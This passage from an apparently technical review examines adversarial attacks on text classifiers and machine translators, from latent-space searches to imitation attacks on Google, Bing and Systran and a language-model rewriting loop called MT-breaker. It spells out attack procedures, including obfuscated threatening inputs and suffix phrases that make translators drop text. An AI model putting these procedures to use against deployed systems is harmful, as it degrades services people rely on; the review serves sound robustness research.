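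An error in the starting point matters less for comparisons between classifiers than for the claim that a particular new sentence is close to the original. The search starts from the same vector for each classifier, but the distance leaves out any change the inverter already made.

### Whether a changed output is an error

Zhao, Dua and Singh show adversarial hypotheses for two captions. The first caption describes a man in blue jean shorts grilling, and the original hypothesis, "The man is walking his dog", contradicts it. The second describes a man walking among large trees, and the original hypothesis, "The man is lost in the woods", is neutral. They give no correct labels for the new hypotheses, so the last column compares each one with its caption.

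| Classifier | New hypothesis | Change of label | Is the new label wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged words | The man is walking by the dog. | contradiction → entailment | yes |
| LSTM | The person is walking a dog. | contradiction → entailment | yes |
| TreeLSTM | A man is winning a race. | contradiction → neutral | probably |
| Averaged words | The man is lost at the woods. | contradiction → neutral | no |
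| LSTM | The man is crying in the woods. | neutral → contradiction | yes |
| TreeLSTM | The man is lost in a bed. | neutral → contradiction | probably not |

A man who is walking among large trees is not in a bed, so "contradiction" is a sensible label for the last hypothesis. The search changed the meaning, and the TreeLSTM apparently responded to the change. Counting this as a successful attack would penalise the classifier for a correct answer.

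Unless the entry for "lost at the woods" is a misprint, its labels show that the classifier was wrong about the original sentence and right about the new one.

The entailment task is likely to include sentences that are close in the latent space but differ in meaning, because SNLI contains true, possible and false descriptions of the same scene, which can differ in only a few words. Latent distance would have to reflect meaning very reliably for a short distance to guarantee the same label.

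Zhao, Dua and Singh acknowledge that their method assumes small changes keep a sentence in the same class, and that this assumption failed in some cases. They argue that the classifiers in those cases needed much larger changes before their output label switched, so the distance can still be used to compare classifiers. This reasonably defends the comparison, but it does not show that an individual adversarial example is an error.

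Human raters could have answered that question. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes an attack that alters texts to fool sentiment and entailment classifiers. Human annotators gave 92.3% of its successful sentiment examples the same label as the original text. In their pilot study, Zhao, Dua and Singh could similarly have shown raters the caption with the new hypothesis and asked them to choose one of the three labels.

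### Latent distance as a measure of robustness

Zhao, Dua and Singh propose using the average latent distance Δz to evaluate a classifier without labelled data, reasoning that a better classifier needs a larger change before its label switches. They searched around 1,260 test sentences for each of the three entailment classifiers and counted how often each classifier had the largest distance for a sentence.

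| Classifier | Average Δz | Share of sentences with the largest Δz | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged words | 0.12 | 0.15 | 62.0% |
| LSTM | 0.14 | 0.18 | 69.6% |
| TreeLSTM | 0.26 | 0.66 | 89.0% |

The order is the same in all three columns, and a sign test gave p < 0.0005. With so many sentences, the TreeLSTM's lead in distance is very unlikely to be an accident of the sample. But there are only three classifiers, and even if distance and accuracy were unrelated, three classifiers would have the same order on both measures one time in six.

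The three classifiers also differ in design, and the more accurate ones are more complex, so complexity could increase the distance for some reason other than accuracy. Training many classifiers of the same design on different amounts of data could separate the two effects. Zhao, Dua and Singh did something similar for images of handwritten digits, with 80 classifiers that differed in layer size, regularisation and amount of training data. Average distance and test accuracy were strongly correlated. This is much better evidence than a comparison of three classifiers, but it is limited to digits.

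Distance cannot measure accuracy in general. A classifier that labels every pair "neutral" never changes its output, so the search never succeeds and the distance has no upper limit, yet its accuracy would be only about one third if the three labels were equally common. An ideal classifier should change its label as soon as the meaning requires it. If the nearest sentence with a different correct label is 0.3 away, a classifier that switches only at 0.5 has missed a real change.

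*Metrics and methods for robustness evaluation of neural networks with generative models* (2020) reports tests of five classifiers on each of three image classification tasks. Some of the classifiers had been trained to resist ordinary adversarial attacks. Robustness scores based on latent distance showed no association with robustness to ordinary attacks. However, the smallest latent changes that fooled a classifier changed the image more, both in its pixels and to the eye, when the classifier was more robust to ordinary attacks. Latent distance can therefore miss differences that other measures detect.

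The size of Δz also depends on the attacker's model. A different ARAE could stretch or compress the latent space, so an average of 0.14 from one ARAE and 0.26 from another would not be comparable. Since the search samples few directions, each value is an upper limit on the shortest distance. A comparison is fair only if all systems are tested with the same generative model, starting sentences and search settings.

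### A criterion that takes meaning into account

Michel, Li and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* that an attack meant to worsen a translation should preserve the meaning of the source and destroy the meaning of the translation. They name Zhao, Dua and Singh among the researchers who avoid the question of whether the altered source keeps its meaning. They point out that if it did not have to, "he's very friendly" would count as a valid adversarial version of "he's very adversarial".

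Their criterion uses two numbers. Let x be the original sentence, x′ the altered one, y a reference translation of x, and M the translator. The source similarity s_src(x, x′) runs from 0 to 1. The damage to the translation is the relative loss of similarity to the reference:

d_tgt = [s_tgt(y, M(x)) − s_tgt(y, M(x′))] / s_tgt(y, M(x))

If the new translation is at least as similar to the reference as the old one, d_tgt is 0. The attack succeeds if

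S = s_src + d_tgt > 1

which means that the translation has lost more than the source has.

Zhao, Dua and Singh introduced "stehen" by replacing "A man and woman sitting on the sidewalk" with "A man and woman stand on the bench". Michel and colleagues ask human raters to score similarity from 0 (completely different meaning) to 5 (same meaning, well written), with 1 for sentences that share a topic but differ in meaning. If a rater gives this pair a 1, dividing by 5 gives s_src = 0.2.

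Google's translation of the original was correct, so s_tgt(y, M(x)) = 1. The new translation is correct for the new sentence, so its similarity to the old reference should equal the similarity between the two English sentences, 0.2. The damage is (1 − 0.2)/1 = 0.8, and S = 0.2 + 0.8 = 1, which is not above the threshold. A rating of 2 would also give S = 0.4 + 0.6 = 1. Under these assumptions, a faithful translator always gets S = 1, because its output changes exactly as much as its input.

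Michel and colleagues mention that the criterion can be adapted for attacks that introduce a chosen word. The source score must then account for whether the source already contains a translation of that word. The "stehen" pair fails this version too, because the new English sentence contains "stand".

Human ratings are expensive, so Michel and colleagues looked for an automatic substitute. They collected ratings for 900 pairs of original and altered French sentences, and for 1,200 pairs of English references and translations. Two people rated each pair, and a third settled any disagreement. The table gives the correlation between each automatic score and the human ratings. METEOR is a word-based measure that also recognises synonyms and related word forms.

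| Sentence pairs | BLEU | METEOR | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| French sources | 0.415 | 0.440 | 0.586 |
| English translations | 0.357 | 0.478 | 0.497 |

chrF was clearly the best of the three for French, but its lead over METEOR in English was not statistically significant. A correlation of 0.586 accounts for only about a third of the variation in the ratings (0.586² ≈ 0.34). For French sentences with swapped letters it fell to 0.383.

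Among the French pairs that people rated 4 or 5, 90% had a chrF above 78 on a scale of 100. But a high chrF does not guarantee a high rating, because changing one letter, as from "not" to "now", can reverse the meaning and still leave chrF high. The altered French sentences had only one to three substituted words, while latent-space attacks can rewrite a whole sentence, so the study does not show how well chrF works for them.

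The score can also miss damage to a translation. In one of their examples, the French for "It was in July 1969" had two misspelled words, and the output changed from "This was in July 1969" to "This is. in 1969.", losing the month. The measured damage was still 0. The reference began "This is", so the worse translation matched it better at that point.

Michel and colleagues used the criterion to compare three ways of using the translator's gradients to choose replacement words. The results for a word-level French-to-English LSTM are typical.

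| Allowed replacements | Source chrF | Damage to the translation | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any word | 74.29 | 25.59 | 99.88 |
| One of the 10 nearest words in the vector space | 77.62 | 15.22 | 92.84 |
| The same word with swapped letters | 86.62 | 23.60 | 110.22 |

On this scale the threshold is 100, and only letter swaps passed it consistently across the translators and languages tested. Restricting replacements to words with nearby vectors did not ensure that their meanings were similar. For example, the search replaced "pourquoi" (why) with "interrogez" (interrogate) in "Pourquoi faire cela ?" (why do this?). This search moved between word vectors instead of sentence codes, but it also assumed that a short distance means a similar meaning.

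Changes in meaning also matter if developers want to use adversarial sentences for training. Michel and colleagues trained French-to-English translation models only on altered sentences, paired with the references for the originals. On normal test sentences, ordinary training gave a chrF of 55.67, training on letter swaps gave 55.60, and training on unrestricted replacements gave 53.39. They attribute the drop to references no longer being correct for the altered sources. Pairing "A man and woman stand on the bench" with the German for sitting on the sidewalk would create the same problem.

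### Natural variation instead of paraphrase

One can reply that Zhao, Dua and Singh were not trying to produce paraphrases. In their introduction, they ask whether a classifier is robust to natural variations in the data when nobody is attacking it. Captions vary in their people, places and activities, and a good translator should handle this variation. On this view, replacing a dim restaurant with a living room is legitimate, and requiring the same meaning tests for something else.

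The reply works for the search for dropped verbs, which compares each new sentence only with its own translation. This search needs only natural sentences and a reliable way to recognise a bad translation, such as a probing function, a human reader or a translation back into English, so it can do without an accurate inverter or a latent space that keeps similar meanings together.

The reply works less well for classifiers. The search counts any change of label as a success, so someone still has to check whether the new label is wrong. Zhao, Dua and Singh also claim more than natural variation, since they define natural adversarial examples as valid, "meaningfully similar" to the original and helpful for interpretation. Replacing an electric guitar with an elephant may produce a natural variation, but not one that is meaningfully similar to the original.

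If variation is the aim, the latent space also loses part of its advantage over ordinary captions, which already vary naturally.

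## Later generative models used for the same search

Some weaknesses of the translation attack come from the ARAE, a small model trained on short captions. Between 2019 and 2024, several groups used other generative models, including variational autoencoders and large pretrained networks, to attack text classifiers. Most of their methods needed the classifier's gradients.

These methods follow three designs. In the first, which Zhao, Dua and Singh used, the attacker encodes a given sentence, shifts the resulting vector slightly and decodes it. In the second, the attacker decodes random vectors into new texts, without starting from an original sentence. In the third, a point in the latent space represents a set of changes to a sentence instead of the sentence itself.

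### Searching near a given sentence

Moraffah and Liu (2024), in *Exploiting Class Probabilities for Black-box Sentence-level Attacks*, replaced the ARAE with OPTIMUS, a variational autoencoder that combines two pretrained language models, BERT as the encoder and GPT-2 as the decoder. They also replaced the random shells with a search that learns from earlier queries:

1. Encode the original text as a code c and choose a starting value for μ, the average shift.
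2. Draw 20 random shifts δ from a Gaussian distribution around μ, decode c + δ for each, and send the 20 texts to the classifier.
3. Use the class probabilities that come back to compute a loss for each text.
4. Adjust μ to favour shifts with a low loss, and return to step 2.

The search runs for at most 50 rounds, or 1,000 queries. The loss of a text x′ is

max(0, log p(correct class) − log p(most probable other class)) + λ · D(x, x′)

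where D measures the difference in meaning from the original text x, using word vectors from a language model. The first term reaches zero when the classifier no longer prefers the correct class. For Gaussian shifts with variance σ², the adjustment in step 4 is

μ ← μ − η · average of [loss(δ) · (δ − μ) / σ²]

where η is the step size. Each sample pushes μ away from itself in proportion to its loss, so on balance μ moves towards the samples with lower losses.

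If a shift lowers the probability of "positive" for a film review from 0.95 to 0.60, the label is still "positive", so a yes-or-no test would record only another failure. But the first term of the loss falls from about 2.94 to 0.41, which shows that the search is moving in a useful direction.

Moraffah and Liu tested how much of the improvement came from the generative model and how much from the feedback. The table shows how often the attacks changed the label of a text that a BERT classifier had labelled correctly. AG News contains news items on four topics, and IMDB contains film reviews.

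| Generative model | Feedback | AG News | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAN | labels | 70.2% | 44.6% |
| Variational autoencoder | none | 69.1% | 40.1% |
| Variational autoencoder | labels | 75.4% | 45.9% |
| Variational autoencoder | probabilities, guided search | 81.2% | 62.2% |

When the search used only labels as feedback, the variational autoencoder outperformed the GAN by 5.2 percentage points on news and 1.3 on film reviews. Using the probabilities to guide the search added another 5.8 points on news and 16.3 on film reviews.

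The comparison has two problems. The GAN results come from OpenAttack's reimplementation, which by default does not perform the search Zhao, Dua and Singh described, and Moraffah and Liu do not say which setting they used. They also say they left out the penalty D for this test, but the figures in the last row are identical to those for the complete method.

They judged text quality only with automatic scores. On IMDB, their adversarial texts had a GPT-2 perplexity of 98.61, compared with 136.92 for the GAN's, but GPT-2 may assign lower perplexity to text from a decoder that is itself based on GPT-2. A grammar checker also found fewer added errors, which supports the claim that the newer decoder produces better text. Later, Al-Lawati, Eshra and colleagues (2026) found in *Diffusion Language Models for Perplexity-Aware Black-Box Attacks* that a trained diffusion language model turns Gaussian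 vectors into far more natural text than a random mapping does.

The 2024 attack is black-box because it needs no parameters or gradients from the classifier. However, it needs class probabilities, which a translation service such as Google's doesn't return. An attacker could try to replace them with a quality estimation score for each translation, which would also change gradually. The search would then look for low scores, but it could find mistakes in the scoring model instead of the translator.

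Sooksatra, Khanal and Rivas (2024), in *On Adversarial Examples for Text Classification by Perturbing Latent Representations*, also started from a given text, but used gradients. They trained a BERT encoder and an LSTM decoder together with a small classifier that predicts a news item's topic from its code. The training minimises

reconstruction loss + λ · classification loss

so that the codes carry information about the topic. To attack a separate LSTM classifier F, they decode the code c, compute F's loss on the decoded text and take a single step:

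c* = c + 0.05 · sign(gradient of the loss with respect to c)

This is the fast gradient sign method applied to a code instead of an image. The code has 512 numbers, so the step has a length of about 1.13 (0.05 × √512). The attack is white-box because the gradient has to pass through F.

The classification loss partly addresses the problem that Shen and colleagues identified, that nothing in training makes an autoencoder give similar sentences similar codes. Exchanging the codes of a sports item and a business item would now increase the loss, but exchanging those of two sports items would not. The published reconstructions show that texts can share a topic and still differ greatly in meaning. A report about American cyclists winning medals in Athens came back as a report about Indian cricket, and one about sanctions on rebels in Burundi became one about Israeli troops in Gaza. Both changes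 happened before the attack had moved the code.

Sooksatra and colleagues count an attack as successful if the classifier F gives the reconstruction the same label as the original text but gives the adversarial text a different label. Their percentages for each topic add up to success rates of about 15% for world news and 33% for science and technology news, with the other two topics in between. These successes don't show that a small change to the original text would fool the classifier, because the reconstruction may have changed the text completely.

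### Generating adversarial texts from scratch

A search near a given sentence must be repeated for each new sentence. Ren, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples on a Large Scale with Generative Models*, instead trained a variational autoencoder to produce adversarial texts directly. Its decoder receives a code and a chosen class. If the class is "negative", the decoder is meant to write a review that people consider negative but the attacked classifier labels positive.

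They first trained the autoencoder and the classifier, a convolutional network called TextCNN, separately on film reviews. Then they fixed the classifier's parameters and continued training the autoencoder with the combined loss

L = L_VAE + φ · L_adv + L_disc

- L_VAE is the variational autoencoder's usual loss, which combines the reconstruction loss with the Gaussian penalty.
- L_adv is the average of −log p(wrong class), where p is the probability from TextCNN. The weight φ sets its importance.
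- L_disc comes from a GAN-style contest between the decoder and additional networks, one for each class, that learn to tell generated reviews from real reviews of that class.

Training requires white-box access to TextCNN because the gradient of L_adv has to pass through it. The gradient then has to pass through the decoder's choice of words, for which Ren and colleagues use the Gumbel-softmax. After training, the attacker can draw random codes and decode any number of reviews without querying the classifier.

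Reviews generated by an ordinary variational autoencoder fooled TextCNN 10.3% of the time on Rotten Tomatoes and 20.1% on IMDB. The combined loss raised these rates to 90.2% and 93.9%. But a generated review has no original with a known label, so counting a success means assuming that the decoder produced a review of the chosen class. Ren and colleagues checked samples of 100 texts by hand and called a text valid if people would assign it to the chosen class and the classifier would not.

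| Data and training | Fooled the classifier | Valid on manual inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes, with L_disc | 90.2% | 75% |
| Rotten Tomatoes, without L_disc | 94.1% | 15% |
| IMDB, with L_disc | 93.9% | 73% |
| IMDB, without L_disc | 94.3% | 12% |

Without L_disc, the easiest way to make the classifier call a "positive" review negative was to write negative words such as "bad". The success rate then counted the classifier's correct answer as an error. The correct "stehen" translations were also counted as errors.

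The model can also rewrite an existing review. In this mode it succeeded in 87.1% of cases on Rotten Tomatoes and 92.8% on IMDB. TextBugger, an attack that misspells words or replaces them with synonyms, succeeded slightly less often (85.1% and 90.5%). Ren and colleagues consider the output fluent, but one of their examples turns "I read the novel some years ago" into "I love the book some years ago". The model's main advantage is speed. After one to three hours of training, it generates each text in 0.014 seconds, compared with 0.05 for TextBugger.

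Besides changing the target network, an attacker adapting this design to translation would need gradients from the translator, which commercial services do not provide. The attacker would also need a substitute for the chosen class, because the correct translation of a sentence cannot be known before the sentence is written.

Song, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, used an ARAE to generate short phrases that mislead a classifier when placed in front of many different texts. They started from 256 random noise vectors and improved each one in up to 1,000 gradient steps, keeping it within a distance of 10 from its starting point. Zhao, Dua and Singh typically found their adversarial hypotheses within a few tenths of the original, but Song and colleagues had no original phrase to stay close to and needed the limit only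 to keep the vectors in a region that the ARAE could decode into readable text. They then chose among the phrases based on the drop in the classifier's accuracy and the phrases' probability under GPT-2.

The phrase "will deliver a deeply affected children from parents" lowered a sentiment classifier's accuracy on negative film reviews from 82.57% to 8.55%. An earlier method that allowed meaningless word sequences lowered it further, to 2.85%. Human raters judged the ARAE-based attack texts natural 44% of the time, compared with 23% for the earlier method and 83% for real text.

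The results on textual entailment are harder to interpret. When the phrase "the man drowned in hospital and died in" preceded neutral hypotheses, accuracy fell from 86.52% to 3.26%. But the phrase adds claims about a drowned man that many captions contradict, so "neutral" may no longer be the correct label.

The search is white-box, but the phrases it finds can transfer to other models. Phrases found with an LSTM sentiment classifier lowered a BERT classifier's accuracy by 14 percentage points on positive reviews and 51 on negative ones.

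### A latent space of perturbations

Bose, Cianflone and Hamilton (2019), in *Generalizable Adversarial Attacks with Latent Variable Perturbation Modeling*, objected that the method of Zhao, Dua and Singh needs a new search for every input and does not efficiently produce varied attacks. Their own model learns a distribution over perturbations. For a text of T words, an LSTM encoder produces the mean and spread of a Gaussian distribution, and the program draws a latent vector from it. An LSTM decoder turns this vector into T shifts δ₁ to δ_T, one for each word. Each new word is then

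x′ᵢ = the word whose vector is nearest to E(xᵢ) + δᵢ

where E(xᵢ) is the vector of the original word. If the shift is small, the nearest word is still the original one and nothing changes.

Training lowers the misclassification loss

max(0, s(correct class) − s(highest-scoring other class))

where s is the classifier's score for the altered text, and it also penalises large shifts. Choosing the nearest word blocks the gradient, so Bose and colleagues replaced it during training with a weighted average of word vectors, in which nearer words count more. On IMDB reviews, this raised the success rate from 9% to 71% on the training data and from 20% to 61% on new reviews. At most 15% of the words in a review could change.

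The attack is white-box during training, and Bose and colleagues left a black-box version to future work. Once trained, the model can attack a new review in a single pass. If the first attempt fails, the attacker can draw another latent vector and use another query to check whether it worked. Bose and colleagues report an "average absolute improvement of 60%" on IMDB from up to 100 such attempts. The first attempt already succeeds on 61% of reviews, so this cannot mean 60 percentage points. If it means that the extra attempts succeeded on 60% of the reviews where the first one failed, the total would be about 84%.

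This design avoids the reconstruction problem because the original text never passes through a decoder, and most of its words stay in place. But it loses the ARAE's ability to reword a whole sentence. In a 200-word review, 30 words could change, each to the word with the nearest available vector. Michel and colleagues found that similarly restricting substitutions to words with nearby vectors did not preserve meaning in French sentences.

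### An image attack in a diffusion autoencoder

In *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026), Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues apply latent-space search to images, using the variational autoencoder from the image generator Stable Diffusion. They encode a photograph and change its code over 150 gradient steps so that the decoded image misleads a surrogate, an image classifier that the attacker controls. They then test the image on other classifiers. At each step, they resize and crop the decoded image in several random ways so that the attack still works when another classifier preprocesses the image differently. A penalty discourages pixel changes larger than 16 on a scale of 255, and a smoothing step every ten rounds removes small irregularities from the change to the code.

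The search needs white-box access only to the surrogate, and its adversarial images transfer to the other classifiers without queries. On 1,000 images, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the attack's success rate averaged 89.9% across nine classifiers including ResNet-50, compared with 83.4% for the best competing method. Across the other eight, the averages were about 88.7% and 81.3%. The lead was largest on classifiers with a different type of architecture from the surrogate. On ViT-B/16, for example, the attack succeeded in 71.3% of cases, compared with 49.5% for the best alternative.

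But the resulting images did not look natural. Eight participants judged only 19.0% of them to be unmodified, compared with 91.5% of the clean photographs. The smoothing made the images look better but lowered the success rate, which would have been 98.2% without it.

Images suit this kind of attack better than text. The decoder outputs pixel values, so the surrogate's gradient can pass back to the latent code without an approximation such as the Gumbel-softmax. A small step in the code also changes large areas of the image slightly and smoothly, whereas in text it may change nothing or replace "guitar" with "accordion". Shaar and colleagues argue that different classifiers respond similarly to these smooth image changes, and that resizing or noise removal is less likely to erase them.

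An image is also easier than a sentence to alter without changing the correct answer. If every pixel stays within a narrow range of its original value, a photograph of a dog normally still shows a dog, and every classifier in the test should give it the same label. Sentences have no comparable numerical limit, and changing one word can require a different translation.

### Whether anyone repeated the attack on a translator

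Four searches of the preprint server arXiv in 2026 found no later attack that explores the latent space of a generative model to make a translation system fail. The searches did not cover the rest of the web, so such an attack may exist.

*Targeted Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation* (Sadrizadeh, Dabiri Aghdam and colleagues, 2023) searches what it calls an embedding space, which contains a vector for each word or piece of a word. *Machine Translation Models Stand Strong in the Face of Adversarial Attacks*, a later paper from 2023, describes the same attack as using gradients "in the latent space". The search moves the vectors and then replaces them with those of real words or pieces of words, so no decoder generates a new sentence from a single code. The attack inserted a chosen keyword into the translation for more than 75% of sentences, but it needs the translator's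 gradients.

*TransFool* (Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and Frossard, 2023) also used gradients, along with word vectors from a language model to keep the altered sentences fluent. These sentences also worked against translators that had not been used in the search. *Masked Adversarial Generation for Neural Machine Translation* (Youbi Idrissi, 2021) trained a generator, based on a language model, to alter source sentences. The method was designed to make a translator more robust during training and does not search a latent space.

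*A Relaxed Optimization Approach for Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation Models* (2023) is the closest counterpart to learning a distribution of attacks. It describes an attack that uses gradients to learn a separate probability distribution for each token of the source sentence. The attacker can then sample new sentences from these distributions and try them on a translator to which the attacker has only black-box access. The distributions are over the tokens themselves, so there is no generative model with a latent space to search.

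## Other ways to make commercial translators fail

Since 2017, researchers have made Google Translate, Bing, Systran, Baidu, DeepL and Yandex fail without searching a latent space. Some attacked a copy of the commercial system, some replaced single words, and one group looked for meaningless strings of letters. The newest methods use a large language model to rewrite the text, in place of the decoder in Zhao, Dua and Singh's attack.

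### Attacking a copy of the translator

An attacker who cannot get gradients from a commercial translator can train a model to imitate it and use the imitation's gradients. Wallace, Stern and Song (2020) did this for the English-to-German systems of Google, Bing and Systran in *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*. They sent about 4.5 million English sentences to each system and trained a model on its translations. On a news test set, the copies came within 0.6 BLEU of the originals (31.5 against 32.0 for Google). Wallace et al. estimate that the training data could cost as little as $10.

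Two systems with the same BLEU score can make different mistakes, so Wallace and colleagues also compared outputs directly, using translators they had trained themselves. A copy's translations scored about 70 BLEU against those of the system it imitated. Two models trained on identical data from different random starting points scored only 62 against each other.

The attack searches for a bad input on the copy:

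1. Choose a loss L that is low when the copy makes the desired error, for example when it gives a particular wrong word a high probability.
2. Compute the gradient of L with respect to the vector of each source token.
3. For every position and every token v in the vocabulary, multiply the vector of v by the gradient at that position. The lower the product, the more the replacement should reduce the loss.
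4. Run the copy on the 50 most promising replacements at each position, and keep the one with the lowest actual loss.
5. Repeat until the copy makes the error, then send the sentence to the commercial system.

In one of the sentences, someone cried for help, saying they were going to die because it was over 100°F. After the attack changed 100 to 102, Google's German translation gave the temperature as 22°C, which is mild. The edit changed the meaning slightly, but 22°C is wrong for either temperature.

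To measure how often such errors carried over, they took 200 news sentences whose German translation contained a word with a listed antonym, and tried to turn that word into its antonym. The last column is the product of the two before it.

| System | Flipped on the copy | Share of those that also worked on the real system | Share of all sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 87.5% | 22.0% | 19% |
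| Bing | 79.5% | 12.0% | 10% |
| Systran | 77.0% | 23.0% | 18% |

The successful edits changed 10% to 13% of the tokens. The program could not insert the target word or its synonyms, but the researchers do not report checking whether the edited English kept its original meaning. Some of the flips may therefore be reasonable translations of sentences whose meaning had changed.

Their other attacks produced text nobody would write by accident. One replaced as many tokens of a threatening sentence as possible without changing the copy's translation. Google translated "miei llll going ro tobobombier the Land" into the German for "I will bomb the country". Between 11% and 17.5% of these inputs also worked on the commercial translators.

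Two further attacks look for a phrase that causes translation errors when added after any sentence. Adding the German word "Siehe" (see) seven times reduced the BLEU score of Systran's translations, measured against its own earlier output, to 5.46, while adding seven random tokens reduced it to about 60. Another phrase made Bing omit the phrase and everything after it in 76 of 100 cases, so a final clause such as "the secret code is HX532" was missing from the German translation.

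Imitating Google's system did help the attacks transfer. When Wallace and colleagues attacked an ordinary model trained on public data, 8.8% of the inputs transferred to Google, which they describe as about half the rate for the copy. They are probably comparing this with the 17.5% for nonsense inputs. If so, they could have achieved about half the transfer rate without first sending Google millions of sentences.

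They also tested a defence on their own translators. The system generates 100 alternative translations and returns one that is close to its first choice but would push an imitator's training in the wrong direction. At the strongest setting, this lowered the transfer of nonsense inputs from 38% to 27%. Part of the remaining transfer is not due to copying, since 11.5% of such inputs also transferred between two models trained on separate halves of the same data. The defence also slows the translator and makes its output slightly worse.

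### Judging success by translating back

A changed sentence has no reference translation. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Crafting Adversarial Examples for Neural Machine Translation*, do without one by translating the output back into the source language. If x̂ is what comes back for the original sentence x, and x̂′ is what comes back for the altered sentence x′, the effect of the attack is

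E(x, x′) = BLEU(x, x̂) − BLEU(x′, x̂′)

The effect is large when round-trip translation preserves the original sentence but not the altered one. Because the formula compares each sentence with its own reconstruction, x′ does not have to mean the same as x.

They attacked two Chinese-to-English models of their own, replacing 20% of the words in each sentence. For each word, a parser removed candidates that would break the grammar, and the program took the ten nearest remaining words in a language model's vector space. It tried all the candidates, made the replacement with the largest effect and repeated this. A second stage then undid some replacements and tried others. The search used only the models' outputs. They sent the finished sentences to Baidu and Bing, then translated the English back with their own model.

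The table gives the round-trip BLEU for sentences that the attack had found on one of these models, a Transformer.

| Chinese input | Baidu | Bing |
|---|---|---|
| Original sentences | 41.81 | 38.15 |
| After the first stage | 16.89 | 14.82 |
| After both stages | 17.30 | 14.68 |

The second stage made almost no difference on the commercial systems, although it raised the average search time from about three minutes per sentence to eight. How much the first stage contributed is also unclear, because Zhang and colleagues give no figures for random word replacement on Baidu and Bing, where scores fell by about 60%. On the same sentences, random replacement lowered the round-trip score of the researchers' own Transformer by more than half (38.65 of 70.90 points).

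The back-translator may also have caused some of the fall. It was fine-tuned on the collections that supplied the test sentences, so it was probably unusually good at restoring the originals. It might restore original wording that the attack had changed, which would lower the score even when the English translation was correct.

Round-trip translation can also miss a serious error. Zhang and colleagues open their paper with a case from October 2020, when Google Translate gave the same Chinese for "John Biden just win the election" and "John Biden just lost the election". The identical Chinese translates back to identical English, presumably with the word "won", which matches neither "win" nor "lost". The two BLEU scores would then be equal and the effect would be zero.

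### Combining gradients with a few queries

In the attack called TransFool, Sadrizadeh and colleagues use gradients from a translator of their own and query the target only to check for success. The search minimises

L_adv + 20 · L_sim + 1.8 · L_LM

The first term is low when the attacker's model assigns the correct translation a low probability. The second grows as the new tokens move away from the old ones, and the third is a language model's loss, which is high for awkward English. After each gradient step, the program replaces every vector with that of the nearest real token, which is still the original token at most positions. If this produces a new sentence, the program may send it to the target system. The program stops when the translation's BLEU score has fallen to 40% of the original's.

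Sadrizadeh and colleagues' attack succeeded on 63% to 70% of sentences against mBART50, an open multilingual translator, depending on the target language. It needed 23 to 36 queries per sentence on average. In the same test, Zhang and colleagues' word replacement succeeded on 40% to 56% of sentences and used 1,262 to 1,782 queries. Sadrizadeh and colleagues' attack does not need a model for the same target language. It succeeded on 62% to 64% of sentences when their own model translated into French and mBART50 into German, or the other way round. They also tried the attack on Google Translate.

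These rates depend on a generous definition of success. An attack changes about one token in six, and it counts as a success if the BLEU score against the reference for the original sentence falls by more than half. Suppose the original translation of a 20-word sentence matches the reference exactly, and the attack changes three words, spaced well apart. A faithful translation of the new sentence would differ from the reference in three words. It would still match 17 of 20 single words, 13 of 19 pairs, 9 of 18 runs of three and 5 of 17 runs of four, so BLEU would fall from 100 to about 54 without any error by the translator. With four changed words it would fall to about 31, which is low enough to count as a success. The similarity term keeps many replacements close in meaning, but some successes may be correct translations of the changed sentences.

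One printed example, found on the researchers' own English-to-French model, shows a clear error. When the attack replaced "Oregon" with "Quebec" in a sentence about the state most eager to join an experiment with 5,000 drivers, the French translation left out the eagerness.

### Nonsense that comes out as English

*TransFool* and the copied models both start from real sentences. *Translate your gibberish* describes a search for strings of seven Russian letters that are not words but that a translator turns into English ones. There are 33⁷, or about 43 billion, such strings. For a string w with the translation T(w), the search minimises

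perplexity(T(w)) − perplexity(w) + penalty

so the best result is an input that the language model GPT-2 finds very improbable and an output that it finds ordinary. The penalty rules out translations that are very short or contain characters other than letters.

The optimiser works without gradients. It keeps a probability distribution over all 43 billion strings, stored as a chain of small tables. In each round it draws 50 strings, has them translated, picks the five with the lowest loss and makes similar strings more probable. Each commercial system received 1,000 queries, or 20 rounds. The latent-space search of Zhao, Dua and Singh had no such graded feedback.

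DeepL translated "быелръъ" as "formerly", Yandex translated "здблоьп" as "hello", and Google translated "ъувщжёь" as "Knight". But it is hard to call these mistranslations, because the strings have no correct translation. Many of the 33 best strings for DeepL came back in Latin letters, which is a sensible way to treat an unknown word. Google translated eleven of its 33 as "Kommersant", perhaps because all eleven begin with ъ, a letter that starts no Russian word but is the emblem of the newspaper *Kommersant*.

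The researchers then joined the strings into longer inputs. Some chains of 49 strings produced long English passages that DeepL could not translate back into Russian. It returned either an unrelated phrase, such as the Russian for "former employees of the company", or nothing. The researchers show this failure to translate back only for DeepL. Their results for Google came from an older version of the translator that an old browser still loaded, and others cannot fully reproduce them.

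### Letting a language model rewrite the text

Zouhar, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Difficult-to-Translate Texts*, interviewed seven specialists who develop or evaluate translation systems, and watched them look for weaknesses. The specialists often began with text that they expected to be difficult, such as idioms or song lyrics, and all seven at some point took text from the internet and edited it. When they noticed a small error, most of them changed the text further to provoke a larger one. The resulting method, MT-breaker, has a language model do the same:

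1. Take an English text as the seed and have the target system translate it.
2. Give the text and its translation to the language model, with the instruction to make the text harder to translate.
3. Send the new version to the target system.
4. Add the new version and its translation to the conversation, and ask for another revision. Stop after ten rounds.
5. Score all the versions by quality estimation and keep the one with the worst translation.

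The attacker needs only the translator's output, as in the latent-space attack. Each seed takes 11 translations per target language, including the seed's own. That is far fewer than the thousands a latent-space search may use, because the language model can base each change on the earlier translations.

They used 100 English seeds from the 2024 WMT contest and five target languages: Czech, German, Chinese, Vietnamese and Polish. Gemini 2.5 Pro did the rewriting. They targeted Google Translate, as of August 2025, and three language models. The quality score runs from 0 to 100 and averages two estimates, one from MetricX-24 and one from a prompted language model. Another prompt produced the naturalness score.

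| English text | Translation quality, Google Translate | Naturalness, all targets |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 85.6 | 92.9 |
| MT-breaker with seeds | 67.0 | 82.7 |
| Worst of ten texts written without feedback | 72.9 | 54.2 |
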